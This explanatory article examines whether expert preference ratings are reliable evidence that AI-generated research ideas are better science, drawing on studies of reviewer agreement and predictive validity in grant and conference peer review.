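# How reliable expert preference is as evidence that AI systems produce better science

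## What does it mean to say that experts prefer AI-generated science?

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write scientific hypotheses, research proposals and whole papers. To judge the quality of this work, researchers often ask specialists to read it. An expert preference judgment is a specialist's score, ranking or choice that rates a research idea or paper against others. Since 2024, many claims about AI and science have rested on such judgments, such as the claim that experts found a system's ideas more novel or preferred its plans 70% of the time. If the judgments are sound, they are some evidence that AI systems have research taste, the ability to tell which research is worth doing before anyone has done it. Funding agencies and journals have depended on the same kind of judgment for decades, so there is an older literature on how far to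 trust it.

### The usual study

In a typical study, an AI system and people trained in the field write hypotheses or proposals on the same list of research topics. The organisers put the texts into one format, remove the names and send the texts to specialists without telling them which ones an AI wrote, a practice called blinding. The specialists score each text or pick the better of two. The organisers then compare the average scores of the AI and human texts, or report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the specialists chose the AI-written text.

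Most of the work in designing a fair comparison is ruling out explanations for a preference that are unrelated to scientific quality. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared human and AI ideas in language-processing research. It matched the topics one for one, because a system that kept to safe topics might lose for that reason alone. Human and AI proposals followed the same template, from problem statement to fallback plan, and an LLM then rewrote them all in a single style. In a small pilot, experts who read the rewritten proposals identified the AI-written ones only half the time, no better than guessing.

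Blinding does not always work so well, because it fails once a reviewer has guessed whether a human or an AI wrote the text. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, also used a shared template but only lightly corrected the grammar of the human texts. Their four reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human-written ones.

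A template also does not change how many drafts lie behind each text. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that an AI system may sample many ideas and submit the best, while each human participant contributes one. The experiment then compares two procedures for producing ideas, and the survey recommends reporting how much generation and selection went into each.

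The judges read anything from brief hypotheses to finished manuscripts. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had scientists rate brief hypotheses about puzzles from their own recent papers. The scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue it. Liu and colleagues had one-page plans scored from 1 to 5 on clarity, choice of methods, planning of resources, and feasibility. They did not include novelty; every writer had started from the same title, background and goal. For *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), fifteen experts read finished manuscripts, scored them on seven scales, and recommended acceptance, revision or rejection.

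The same word can mean different things in different studies. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses "feasibility" to mean what a typical PhD-level researcher could manage in one or two months, which would rule out most of experimental biology. So a reader who sees "preferred" in a headline needs to find out which scale was used and what kind of text was rated.

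Readers also need to know what the experts compared the AI-written text with. The 70% figure above comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which compared plans from a model after special training with plans from the same model before it, and included no human-written plans. For *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), biomedical experts compared Google's Co-Scientist with three other AI models on 11 research goals. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), experts recommended pursuing the AI-generated hypothesis as a serious project in 76% of their assessments, but they didn't compare it with an alternative. That result may be encouraging, but nobody knows what share the same experts would have recommended if a good graduate student had written the hypotheses.

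### Why evaluators ask experts at all

A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, but most scientific questions have no such automatic check. Goel and colleagues say that the ideal way to evaluate a research plan is to carry it out, but that this is usually impractical for open-ended questions. In medicine, trying out plans of unknown quality would also raise ethical problems.

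Collecting expert preferences takes far less time than testing ideas. Carrying out one idea can take months or years, and a fair comparison needs dozens of ideas each from AI systems and human researchers. The reviewers whom Si and colleagues recruited spent about 32 minutes on each review. Preference is also the only evidence available when someone must decide which idea to fund. Bao and colleagues, who collected expert ratings on a very large scale, still describe expert judgment as one form of evidence among several, alongside adoption by other scientists, empirical validation and long-term scholarly impact.

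### From "preferred" to "better"

Expert preference for AI-generated work is evidence of better science only if three conditions hold. The experts must have seen a real difference between the AI-written and the human-written work, that difference must be in scientific worth, and the worth they saw on paper must remain when the idea is carried out.

Scores depend on who is judging and which ideas are in the sample, so with few of either, a gap between two averages can be due to chance. Small samples can also hide a real difference. In the physics study by Liu and colleagues, human reviewers gave AI-written proposals an average of 3.51 out of 5 and human-written ones 3.52. But there were only eight human-written proposals and their scores varied widely, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of a few tenths of a point in either direction.

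Even if every judge in a large panel prefers the AI-written proposals, they may be responding to length, tidy structure, or fashionable vocabulary. Adding more judges doesn't remove a bias that most of them share, and it makes the wrong answer look more certain. Template and style rewriting are meant to guard against this bias, but no single statistic can establish that the judges' preference reflects better science.

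The last step can fail even when nobody has misjudged anything. A hypothesis may be promising given everything known at the time, but the effect may turn out to be absent or the data too noisy to show it. Such failures don't by themselves undo a preference for AI-written ideas, because human ideas fail this way too. They would undo it if AI-written ideas lost more of their apparent worth in testing than human-written ones, but ratings of unexecuted ideas can't show whether that happens.

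Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, sorting evaluations into five levels by the strength of the claim each can support, from "surface plausibility" at the bottom to "scientific contribution" at the top. Performance calibrated against human judgments or practical outcomes is one level below the top. They mark the top level as a direction for future evaluations.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

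Proposal quality is hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, treat it as a hidden quantity and each reviewer's score as an imperfect indicator of it. Researchers could check the scores against an accepted standard of quality, but none exists for grant proposals. A large part of the literature instead examines how much the scores differ from one another, which is much easier.

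This invented example shows how the measures differ. Three judges, Ana, Ben and Cleo, score four hypotheses from 1 to 10 without seeing the second column.

| Hypothesis | Written by | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | AI system | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Q | AI system | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5.7 |
| R | person | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 |
| S | person | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3.3 |

The AI-written hypotheses average 6.0 and the human-written ones 3.7. All three judges give the AI system the higher average, and when each AI-written hypothesis is paired with each human-written one, the AI-written hypothesis scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs.

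*Inter-rater agreement* is the degree to which different judges give the same item the same verdict. Ben is always two points harsher than Ana, but they rank the four hypotheses in the same order, so whether they agree depends on whether we compare their scores or their rankings. Cleo ranks the hypotheses in a different order (Q, S, P, R).

The simplest measure of whether two judges rank items in the same order is *pairwise agreement*, how often they prefer the same item of a pair. Four hypotheses make six pairs. Ana and Ben agree on all six, while Ana and Cleo agree on three, which is no better than chance, because two judges who tossed coins would pick the same item half the time. A figure below 50% means either bad luck in a small sample or judges with opposed tastes. Pairwise agreement of 60% is only a fifth of the way from chance to unanimity.

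A 50% win rate means that judges preferred AI-written work as often as human-written work. This can happen whether the judges agree perfectly with one another or are guessing.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than the judge or the occasion. The usual estimate is the intraclass correlation, which normally falls between 0 and 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain that it drops below 0.5 once the unwanted variation exceeds the variation of interest, and that analysts often regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent. Other rules of thumb are more lenient. Erosheva and colleagues, for example, use one for grant review that counts values of 0.6 and above as good, so it is safer to rely on the number itself than on a label such as "good".

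The intraclass correlation also has different versions. One measures consistency, ignoring any constant gap between judges, while another measures absolute agreement and counts such a gap as disagreement. For Ana and Ben alone, consistency is a perfect 1 and absolute agreement is 0.68. Including Cleo lowers absolute agreement to 0.29. These values describe the reliability of a single judge's scores. The average of a panel's scores is more reliable, and a published figure may refer to either.

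When the verdicts are categories, such as "pursue" and "drop", analysts often use *kappa*, which is agreement corrected for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If a score of 5 or more counts as "pursue", Ana agrees with Ben on two of the four hypotheses and with Cleo on two, but kappa is 0.2 for Ana and Ben and −0.33 for Ana and Cleo. Kappa is lower for Ana and Cleo because each says "pursue" three times out of four. Two judges who say "pursue" that often would agree on more than 60% of items by chance, so agreeing on half is worse than chance. Kappa can also be low when judges hardly ever differ, if nearly every item belongs in one category, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) describe in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. They warn against comparing kappa values between studies except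 in broad terms.

*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement among judges with the disagreement expected from random scoring. It works for any number of judges and allows missing scores, which is useful when each reviewer has read only some of the proposals. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the customary interpretation: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, values from 0.67 to just below 0.80 support tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. Zero means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative value suggests that the judges systematically disagree. For the table above, alpha is about 0.2.

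So the invented panel clearly prefers the AI system, even though its members agree poorly about the individual hypotheses. This is possible because a panel can detect an average difference between two groups of hypotheses without being able to say with any confidence which hypothesis is best. The average difference may be enough for someone who wants to know how good a system is, but someone with money for a single experiment needs to know which hypothesis to test.

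*Test-retest reliability* is how closely a judge's scores agree when they score the same item twice. If Ana rereads P two weeks later and gives it a 6 this time, the change in score did not come from P. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, stress that scores must be reliable to be valid, because scores that are mostly noise cannot predict anything.

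*Predictive validity* is how well scores forecast a later outcome. Suppose a laboratory tests all four hypotheses, and the experiments support Q and S but not P and R. The AI system and the human writers then have one success each, despite the panel's preference. Only Cleo's scores predicted this usefully, with the two highest going to Q and S. An organiser who had dropped Cleo as an unreliable outlier would have raised the panel's consistency to 1 but lost those scores. Real panels are rarely so neat, but Erosheva and colleagues note that editors and funders may deliberately seek reviewers with different expertise, accepting lower agreement to make better decisions.

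The answer also depends on the *outcome measure*, the later result used to check the experts' judgment. This could be an experimental effect, a successful replication or a citation count, and an idea can do well on one and badly on another. Citations are the easiest to collect, but some researchers object that they track neither novelty nor rigour.

Estimated reliability also depends on which items are in the sample. Suppose a funder had paid only for P and Q, the two hypotheses with the highest averages, and an analyst later studied those two alone. Their averages are close, at 6.3 and 5.7, but the judges disagree about each as much as before. The estimated reliability falls from 0.29 to zero, although no score has changed. This is called *range restriction*. When only items of similar quality remain, there is little true variation for scores to reflect, and their correlations with other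 measures, including later success, also weaken. This matters a great deal for research on grants, because funders seldom release data on rejected applications and unfunded projects often have no results to check. The same can happen in studies of AI-written ideas when a system filters its output before any judge sees it.

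## How much do reviewers of grants and papers agree with one another?

Researchers have measured agreement among expert reviewers since the 1960s, and most have found less than funders and editors would like. Their estimates range from no agreement to a level some statisticians call good. Much of that variation comes from which proposals or papers each team included.

### Grant proposals

The most pessimistic estimate comes from a simulated review. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of biomedical research, keeps its review meetings confidential, so a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison staged its own. The group recruited experienced NIH reviewers and gave them 25 real cancer-research applications with the applicants' names changed. As at the NIH, three assigned reviewers scored each application from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and a panel then discussed the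 better-scoring half.

In 2018 the group published an analysis of what 43 reviewers had written before they met. Reviewers of the same application did not agree about its quality, either in their scores or in the strengths and weaknesses they listed. The estimated reliability of a single reviewer was zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.14. The reviewers also had no common way of turning a list of weaknesses into a score, so two of them could find the same number of faults in a proposal and still score it differently. But Elizabeth Pier, who led the analysis, told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was very consistent internally.

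Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, had already reported that discussion brought reviewers closer to others on their own panel, but did not bring the four panels closer to one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 across all the assigned reviewers before discussion. After discussion, it averaged 0.67 within a panel, just about enough for tentative conclusions. Agreement between panels fell from 0.23 on the preliminary scores to −0.05 on the final ones, slightly worse than chance.

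One application, which the researchers call "Molloy", entered two of the panels with the same average score, 3.0. In the first panel, all three reviewers had moved to a 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair remarked that this was still a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems, and all three changed to a worse score, 5. The second panel left it at 3. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that panels that spent more time talking about scores in this way converged more, with a correlation of 0.94, though this is based on only four panels.

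If discussion had mainly brought out facts about the applications, the panels' scores should have moved closer together, since every panel had the same facts. It seems more likely that each panel developed its own idea of what a score of 4 means. The evidence that the panels moved further apart is weak, because only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, and the increase in the gap between panels just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). But Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish study in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion did not improve reliability there either. So one expert panel's consensus on an AI-written proposal is weak evidence of what a second panel would decide.

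Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, collected 48 proposals for the R01, the NIH's main research grant, from 12 areas of science. The NIH had funded half of them at the first attempt and turned the other half down. Each of 412 scientists reviewed three proposals, so every proposal had about 26 reviewers instead of the usual three. With that many, Forscher and colleagues could separate the variation due to the proposals from the variation due to the reviewers.

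Very little of the variation in scores came from differences between the proposals. For overall impact, the score that counts most in funding decisions, the researchers estimate that the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2 and that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Both figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for one reviewer. Reviewers agreed even less about a proposal's significance, where it would take 17 to 21 of them to reach 0.5. The wording of the critiques varied more still, although the researchers measured it crudely, by counting words of various types.

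The reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because past grants and publications are easy to count. A blinded comparison of AI and human ideas removes that criterion, so the judges must rely on qualities such as significance and innovation, on which these reviewers were particularly unreliable.

The largest recent estimate, from *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. The paper analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Averaging all the reviews of an application, usually three to five, raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, which the paper treats as the threshold for good reliability, would require 8 to 14 reviewers. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*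 (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) examined 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found a reliability of 0.26 for a single reviewer.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications. A funder could correct for some reviewers being harsher than others, but the study calculated that removing every difference in strictness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%.

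### Papers

Reviewers of finished papers show low agreement, even though they can see the results. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean reliability of 0.34 for a single review and a mean kappa of 0.17. Larger studies tended to report lower agreement, and the paper concludes that the studies reporting high agreement are less credible.

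*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (2013) examined a German journal whose reviewers usually recommended revision. Such lopsided verdicts can lower kappa, so the study used an alternative version of it and found substantial agreement about acceptance, though not about rejection. This is a fair objection to the kappa of 0.17, but it doesn't affect the 0.34, which comes from other statistics.

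The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice tested how often a different set of reviewers would reverse a decision, which the coefficients above do not measure. Both times, they sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Each accepted about a quarter of the papers, but only half of the papers that the other accepted.

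By 2021 the conference had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers suspected that reviewing had become more random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found no sign that it had. This time the committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. As before, one committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted. Only 15% of rejected papers would have been accepted on a second review.

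As in Wisconsin, discussion did little to increase agreement between committees. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 when the first reviews came in and 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had talked. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One recommended 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that these choices also depend on how widely a paper will appeal, which may be more subjective than its quality. Even so, experts asked to pick the best few ideas from a long list face this harder task of identifying outstanding work.

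The organisers later showed committee members the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the difference. In 48% of responses, the committee member said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7% the respondent thought the other committee had been right. Careless reviewing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because co-authors, who knew the work well, disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better.

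Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a reviewer's score is personal opinion. They split each score into the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, how harsh the reviewer generally is, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and that paper. After removing harshness, they found that the shared part and the remainder were almost equal, and concluded that about half of the variation in scores is subjective. The subjective share is probably higher. If half the variation were shared, average scores from three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75 between committees. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies that only about 30% of the variation in a single reviewer's scores is shared.

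### Were the applications too similar?

One objection to the Wisconsin result of zero agreement is that the applications may have differed too little in quality for the scores to show much agreement, a problem called range restriction. All 25 eventually won funding, some after revision.

In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee found a reliability of 0.37 for a single reviewer across all 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. When they kept only the applications with the best scores, the estimate dropped, in several cases to zero. Their fuller 2021 analysis added a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, where reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for three reviewers together. In both sets, the estimate stayed at or near zero until they included roughly the top 70% of applications. They also explain that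 with only two or three scores per application, the usual statistical method can return exactly zero when the true value is higher.

The Wisconsin study suggests that reviewers struggle to rank strong applications. It does not show that they can't tell good applications from bad ones, and the researchers said the result might not hold for a full pool of applications. Even the finding about strong applications is weakened somewhat by an objection from Erosheva and colleagues, who argue that the reviewers were scoring each application against everything the NIH might receive, and might make finer distinctions if asked to compare only the strong ones.

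Range restriction probably doesn't explain the whole result, however. Nine of the 25 applications Pier and colleagues used were original versions that the NIH had turned down, so the pool was more varied than "funded applications" suggests. Erosheva and colleagues' demonstration also exaggerates the effect somewhat, because they selected the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. This narrows the spread of average scores more than selection by an earlier, separate panel would. Similarity among the applications also can't explain why the Wisconsin panels' scores moved further apart after discussion, because the applications hadn't changed.

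The experiment with 412 scientists is a better test, since half of its proposals had failed at the first attempt. In the original NIH reviews, the funded half averaged 1.9 and the unfunded half 3.9 on a nine-point scale. Yet the reliability of three reviewers was only 0.2, a third of what Erosheva and colleagues found for the full range of NIH applications. The objection still applies in part, because the rejected proposals were all good enough to win funding after revision, so the pool contained no hopeless ones. The gap in true quality was also probably smaller than two points, since some proposals were funded or rejected by luck. Even so, reviewers can barely separate proposals that win funding at once from proposals that win it a little later. Many of the hard decisions for a funder with little money are between proposals like these.

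The objection mostly doesn't apply to the Norwegian and Austrian estimates or the NeurIPS experiments, because they include unsuccessful applications and papers. The table compares the estimates. Its single-reviewer figures for the 412-scientist study and NeurIPS are converted from the panel-average figures, assuming three reviewers.

| Source | What the experts reviewed | One reviewer | Average of the panel |
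|---|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues | 25 NIH applications, all eventually funded | 0.08 | about 0.2 |
| Forscher and colleagues | 48 NIH proposals, half rejected at first | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690 applications to Norwegian funders | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 |
| Mutz and colleagues | 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 72 biomedical applications, full range | 0.37 | 0.64 |
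| Bornmann and colleagues | 19,443 journal manuscripts | 0.34 | – |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | 882 NeurIPS papers | about 0.3 | 0.58 |

When submissions span the full range of quality, a single expert's score has a reliability of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and the average score of a typical panel has a reliability of 0.5 to 0.65. The reliability of the NeurIPS committees came close to the 0.6 that Erosheva and colleagues count as good, but a second committee rejected half of the papers that the first had accepted.

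Reviewers may not be equally good at judging applications at every level of quality. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Measured by the gap between their scores, however, the same reviewers agreed less on the poorer applications, although both scores usually fell on the same side of the funding line.

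### Should experts agree at all?

Another reply accepts that agreement is low but denies that this is a fault. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, argues that researchers who see low reliability as a failure of peer review overlook disagreement that is appropriate. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, held that scientists share values such as accuracy and simplicity but apply them differently. Two competent reviewers who both value novelty and rigour may likewise reasonably differ over what counts as novel, or how much rigour to give up for novelty. Reviewers may also reasonably disagree because an editor chose them for their different expertise.

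Cortes and Lawrence add that committees can agree for bad reasons. If two committees accepted papers by number of references, their decisions would be consistent and wrong. Since reviewers will make mistakes, some variety in those mistakes may be useful, because it stops one type of paper from being rejected everywhere.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers may disagree because some of them notice things that others miss. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject would agree with one another more than general panel members did, but these specialists disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may see more to argue about, or funders may send them the most difficult applications. At NeurIPS, some decisions differed because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. In such cases the minority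 view is worth more than the average, and a study that reports only mean scores would hide it.

This reading could even explain why the Wisconsin reviewers didn't turn weaknesses into scores in the same way, since one reviewer may reasonably consider a single flaw fatal while another lists five that hardly matter. Expertise seems less likely to explain why three reviewers changed their scores after the chair's remark. Committee members at NeurIPS also attributed nearly half of the split decisions to borderline papers that could have gone either way, and those splits don't reflect a clash of scientific values.

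One way to separate principled disagreement from noise would be to measure test-retest reliability by having reviewers score the same proposal twice. A reviewer who gives a proposal a low score because it lacks novelty should do so again a month later, but one who was tired or had just read something brilliant may not. Few funders ask reviewers for a second score. In the Norwegian data, the application, reviewer, programme and funder together account for less than half of the variation in disagreement, and Hesselberg and colleagues can't say how much of the rest reflects considered opinion and how much reflects the reviewer's mood that day.

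It makes little difference to an applicant whether reviewers disagree because their scores are noisy or because they differ on principle. Hesselberg and colleagues argue that a process is unreliable if changing the reviewers would probably reverse the decision, however well each reviewer can defend the score. The distinction matters more to someone comparing AI-written and human-written ideas. Adding judges reduces the noise, but if the experts differ on principle, the result depends on whom the organisers recruited. A panel of theorists might prefer the AI system's proposals and a panel of experimentalists the human ones, without either panel being mistaken.

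## Do reviewers' scores predict how the research turns out?

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong about the research, so funders also need to know whether scores predict results. Most of the evidence comes from grants, because funders keep the scores and can later count the papers and citations each project produced. Two teams studied the same grants in the largest data set, from the NIH, within a year of each other and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

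### The dispute over NIH grants

The NIH turns reviewers' scores into a percentile, the share of applications to the same review group that scored at least as well, so lower is better. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these percentiles with the output of 137,215 R01 grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on them. They left out rejected applications, because a project may produce little simply for lack of money.

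The average grant in their data had a percentile of about 14, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse produced 14.6% fewer papers and 18.6% fewer citations. To see how much of this a funder could have learnt from the applicant's CV, Li and Agha compared grants reviewed by the same group in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers, citations and grants, career stage and institution. The gap was then 7.3% for papers, 14.8% for citations and 14% for patents. It was widest for the most successful work, at 22% for papers in the most-cited 0.1%. So the reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that the CVs did not contain.

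In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) objected that many of these grants had scores that would no longer win funding. The NIH now seldom funds anything beyond the 20th percentile, and some of its institutes stop at about the 10th. They reanalysed only the 102,740 grants that had scored 20 or better. Within that group, percentiles accounted for about 1% of the variation in output. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a more productive grant has a better score than a less productive one, was 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible percentile, zero, 17% never earned a citation. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the top fifth of applications and the NIH could then choose among them by lottery.

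Both findings can be right because the difference in average citations is small compared with the variation between grants. The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A drop of 18.6% is about 54 citations, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.09, so percentiles account for a little under 1% of the variation in the full data too. Fang and colleagues' narrower range therefore doesn't explain why the scores look poor. Citations fell faster within that range, by 9.6 per percentile point compared with roughly six in the full data. The difference in averages is real, and an agency that awards thousands of grants should want the extra citations, but someone choosing between two good applications learns almost nothing from their scores.

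The teams also broadly agree about the very best applications. Li and Agha found the steepest relationship between scores and outcomes there. Grants with percentiles near zero produced 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile, and that difference is as large as the average grant's total number of such papers. There was hardly any difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles. Fang and colleagues found that grants with percentiles of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but saw no similar break from 3 onwards. NIH panels seem able to recognise a few exceptional applications, but are much less successful in the range where most funding decisions fall.

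### Studies of single funders

Several NIH institutes have checked their own grants and found no correlation between reviewers' percentile scores and the grants' output. Fang and colleagues cite one such study of more than 400 renewals at the general medical sciences institute and another of 1,492 grants at the heart, lung and blood institute. There was also no correlation among 1,755 grants from the mental health institute, although the investigators' earlier funding and publications predicted citations moderately well.

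Part of the conflict with Li and Agha is over whether to divide results by grant money. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) followed 6,873 heart-institute grants and counted the papers that were cited more often than 90% of similar papers. Better-scored grants produced slightly more of them, with an AUC of 0.52. But they also had bigger budgets, and the relationship disappeared when the analysts counted top papers per million dollars. That measure can make sense for a funder that wants the most good papers for its budget. But testing reviewers' judgment means finding out whether the better-scored project was better, and dividing by dollars can hide that, because large grants may yield less per dollar even when the science is excellent.

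*The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) reports a much more favourable figure. The team studied a biomedical programme that received 2,063 applications over eight years and funded 227. Scores accounted for 44% of the variation in citations, but only after the team averaged the citations of grants with the same score. Averaging removes most of the scatter that makes individual grants hard to predict. When the team split individual grants at the median score, the better-scored half earned significantly more citations, but that difference, converted to the same scale, accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Most of the citations (89%) went to 30% of the grants.

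Gallo and Glisson reviewed 48 studies of this kind in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (2018). Among the studies that compared funded with unfunded applicants, 91% found at least some predictive validity, compared with 71% of the studies that did not include unfunded applicants. Many of the effects were small. Gallo and Glisson conclude that reviewers can distinguish poor projects from good ones, but cannot distinguish good projects from great ones.

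In 2009 the US Congress gave the NIH $10.4 billion as part of an economic stimulus, and the NIH spent some of it on applications that reviewers had judged worthy but that had missed the funding cutoff. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared these projects with those funded in the normal way. Per dollar, the stimulus projects' papers had 13.8% less impact, and the projects were less likely to produce a paper in the most-cited 5%, though no more likely to produce nothing at all. The gap almost disappeared after adjusting for characteristics such as team size, recent grant money and the institution's record of winning grants. This suggests that the NIH had selected productive teams more than better ideas.

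The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's stimulus grants did no worse than its regular grants in citation impact per dollar. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 stimulus grants with 458 regular ones and found a median citation impact per million dollars of 2.15 for the stimulus grants and 2.03 for the regular ones. However, the stimulus grants were smaller and shorter, which may have inflated their per-dollar figure.

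These studies all used panel verdicts, which may hide differences between panel members. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, obtained individual reviewers' scores for 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. They measured each reviewer's expertise by using a language model to compare the proposal's text with the reviewer's publications. Only funded proposals have results, so they tried to correct for this by first modelling which proposals won funding. The model included the reviewer's workload, which affects the funding decision but should not affect the research.

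Across all reviewers, scores barely predicted results. But in the quarter of reviews where the reviewer's own work was closest to the proposal, a score worse by one-fifth of the scale was associated with 63% fewer citations and 20% fewer papers. The other reviewers' scores did not predict results. These specialists were usually right when they scored a proposal badly, but often badly wrong when they scored one well. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that specialists may overestimate the importance of their own field or promote it strategically.

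These results depend on the workload assumption, and the foundation did not assign proposals at random, so specialists may have received the mainstream proposals, whose results are easier to predict. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) addresses this problem with an experiment that randomly assigns proposals to reviewers and measures the reviewers' prediction errors. The planned reviewing dates in the registry entry, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, are December 2025 to January 2026.

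### The 2014 NeurIPS papers, seven years later

With papers, researchers can also follow the rejected work, since most authors submit it elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment with two committees, also looked up citation counts for the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' average scores and later citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

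This is the clearest evidence for that view, but some of the contrast arises because the accepted papers were the top quarter, so their scores varied less. If scores tracked citations equally well at every level, a rough calculation suggests that the narrower range alone would reduce a correlation of 0.22 to about 0.15. The observed correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the remaining difference is not conclusive. The 0.22 also leaves out 584 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could not find. Many of these probably had few citations or never appeared, so including them might have strengthened the correlation. But rejected papers with better scores may have had a better chance at another leading conference, and the publicity there would have brought them citations.

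Even with the correlation among rejected papers, reviewers can make large mistakes. The most-cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

NeurIPS had also asked reviewers whether each paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, their answers correlated weakly with citations (0.16), though more strongly than the quality scores did. The best predictor, at 0.25, was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and papers more likely to be cited.

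### Problems with the outcome measures

Some of the weakness in these correlations comes from how researchers measure success, so reviewers may know more than the correlations suggest. But other flaws in the measures make reviewers look better than they are.

| Problem | Effect on the apparent link between scores and results |
|---|---|
| Only funded projects have results to count | Weakens it |
| Funders pick the most promising low-scoring applications and get applicants to fix their faults | Weakens it |
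| Citations depend partly on chance | Weakens it |
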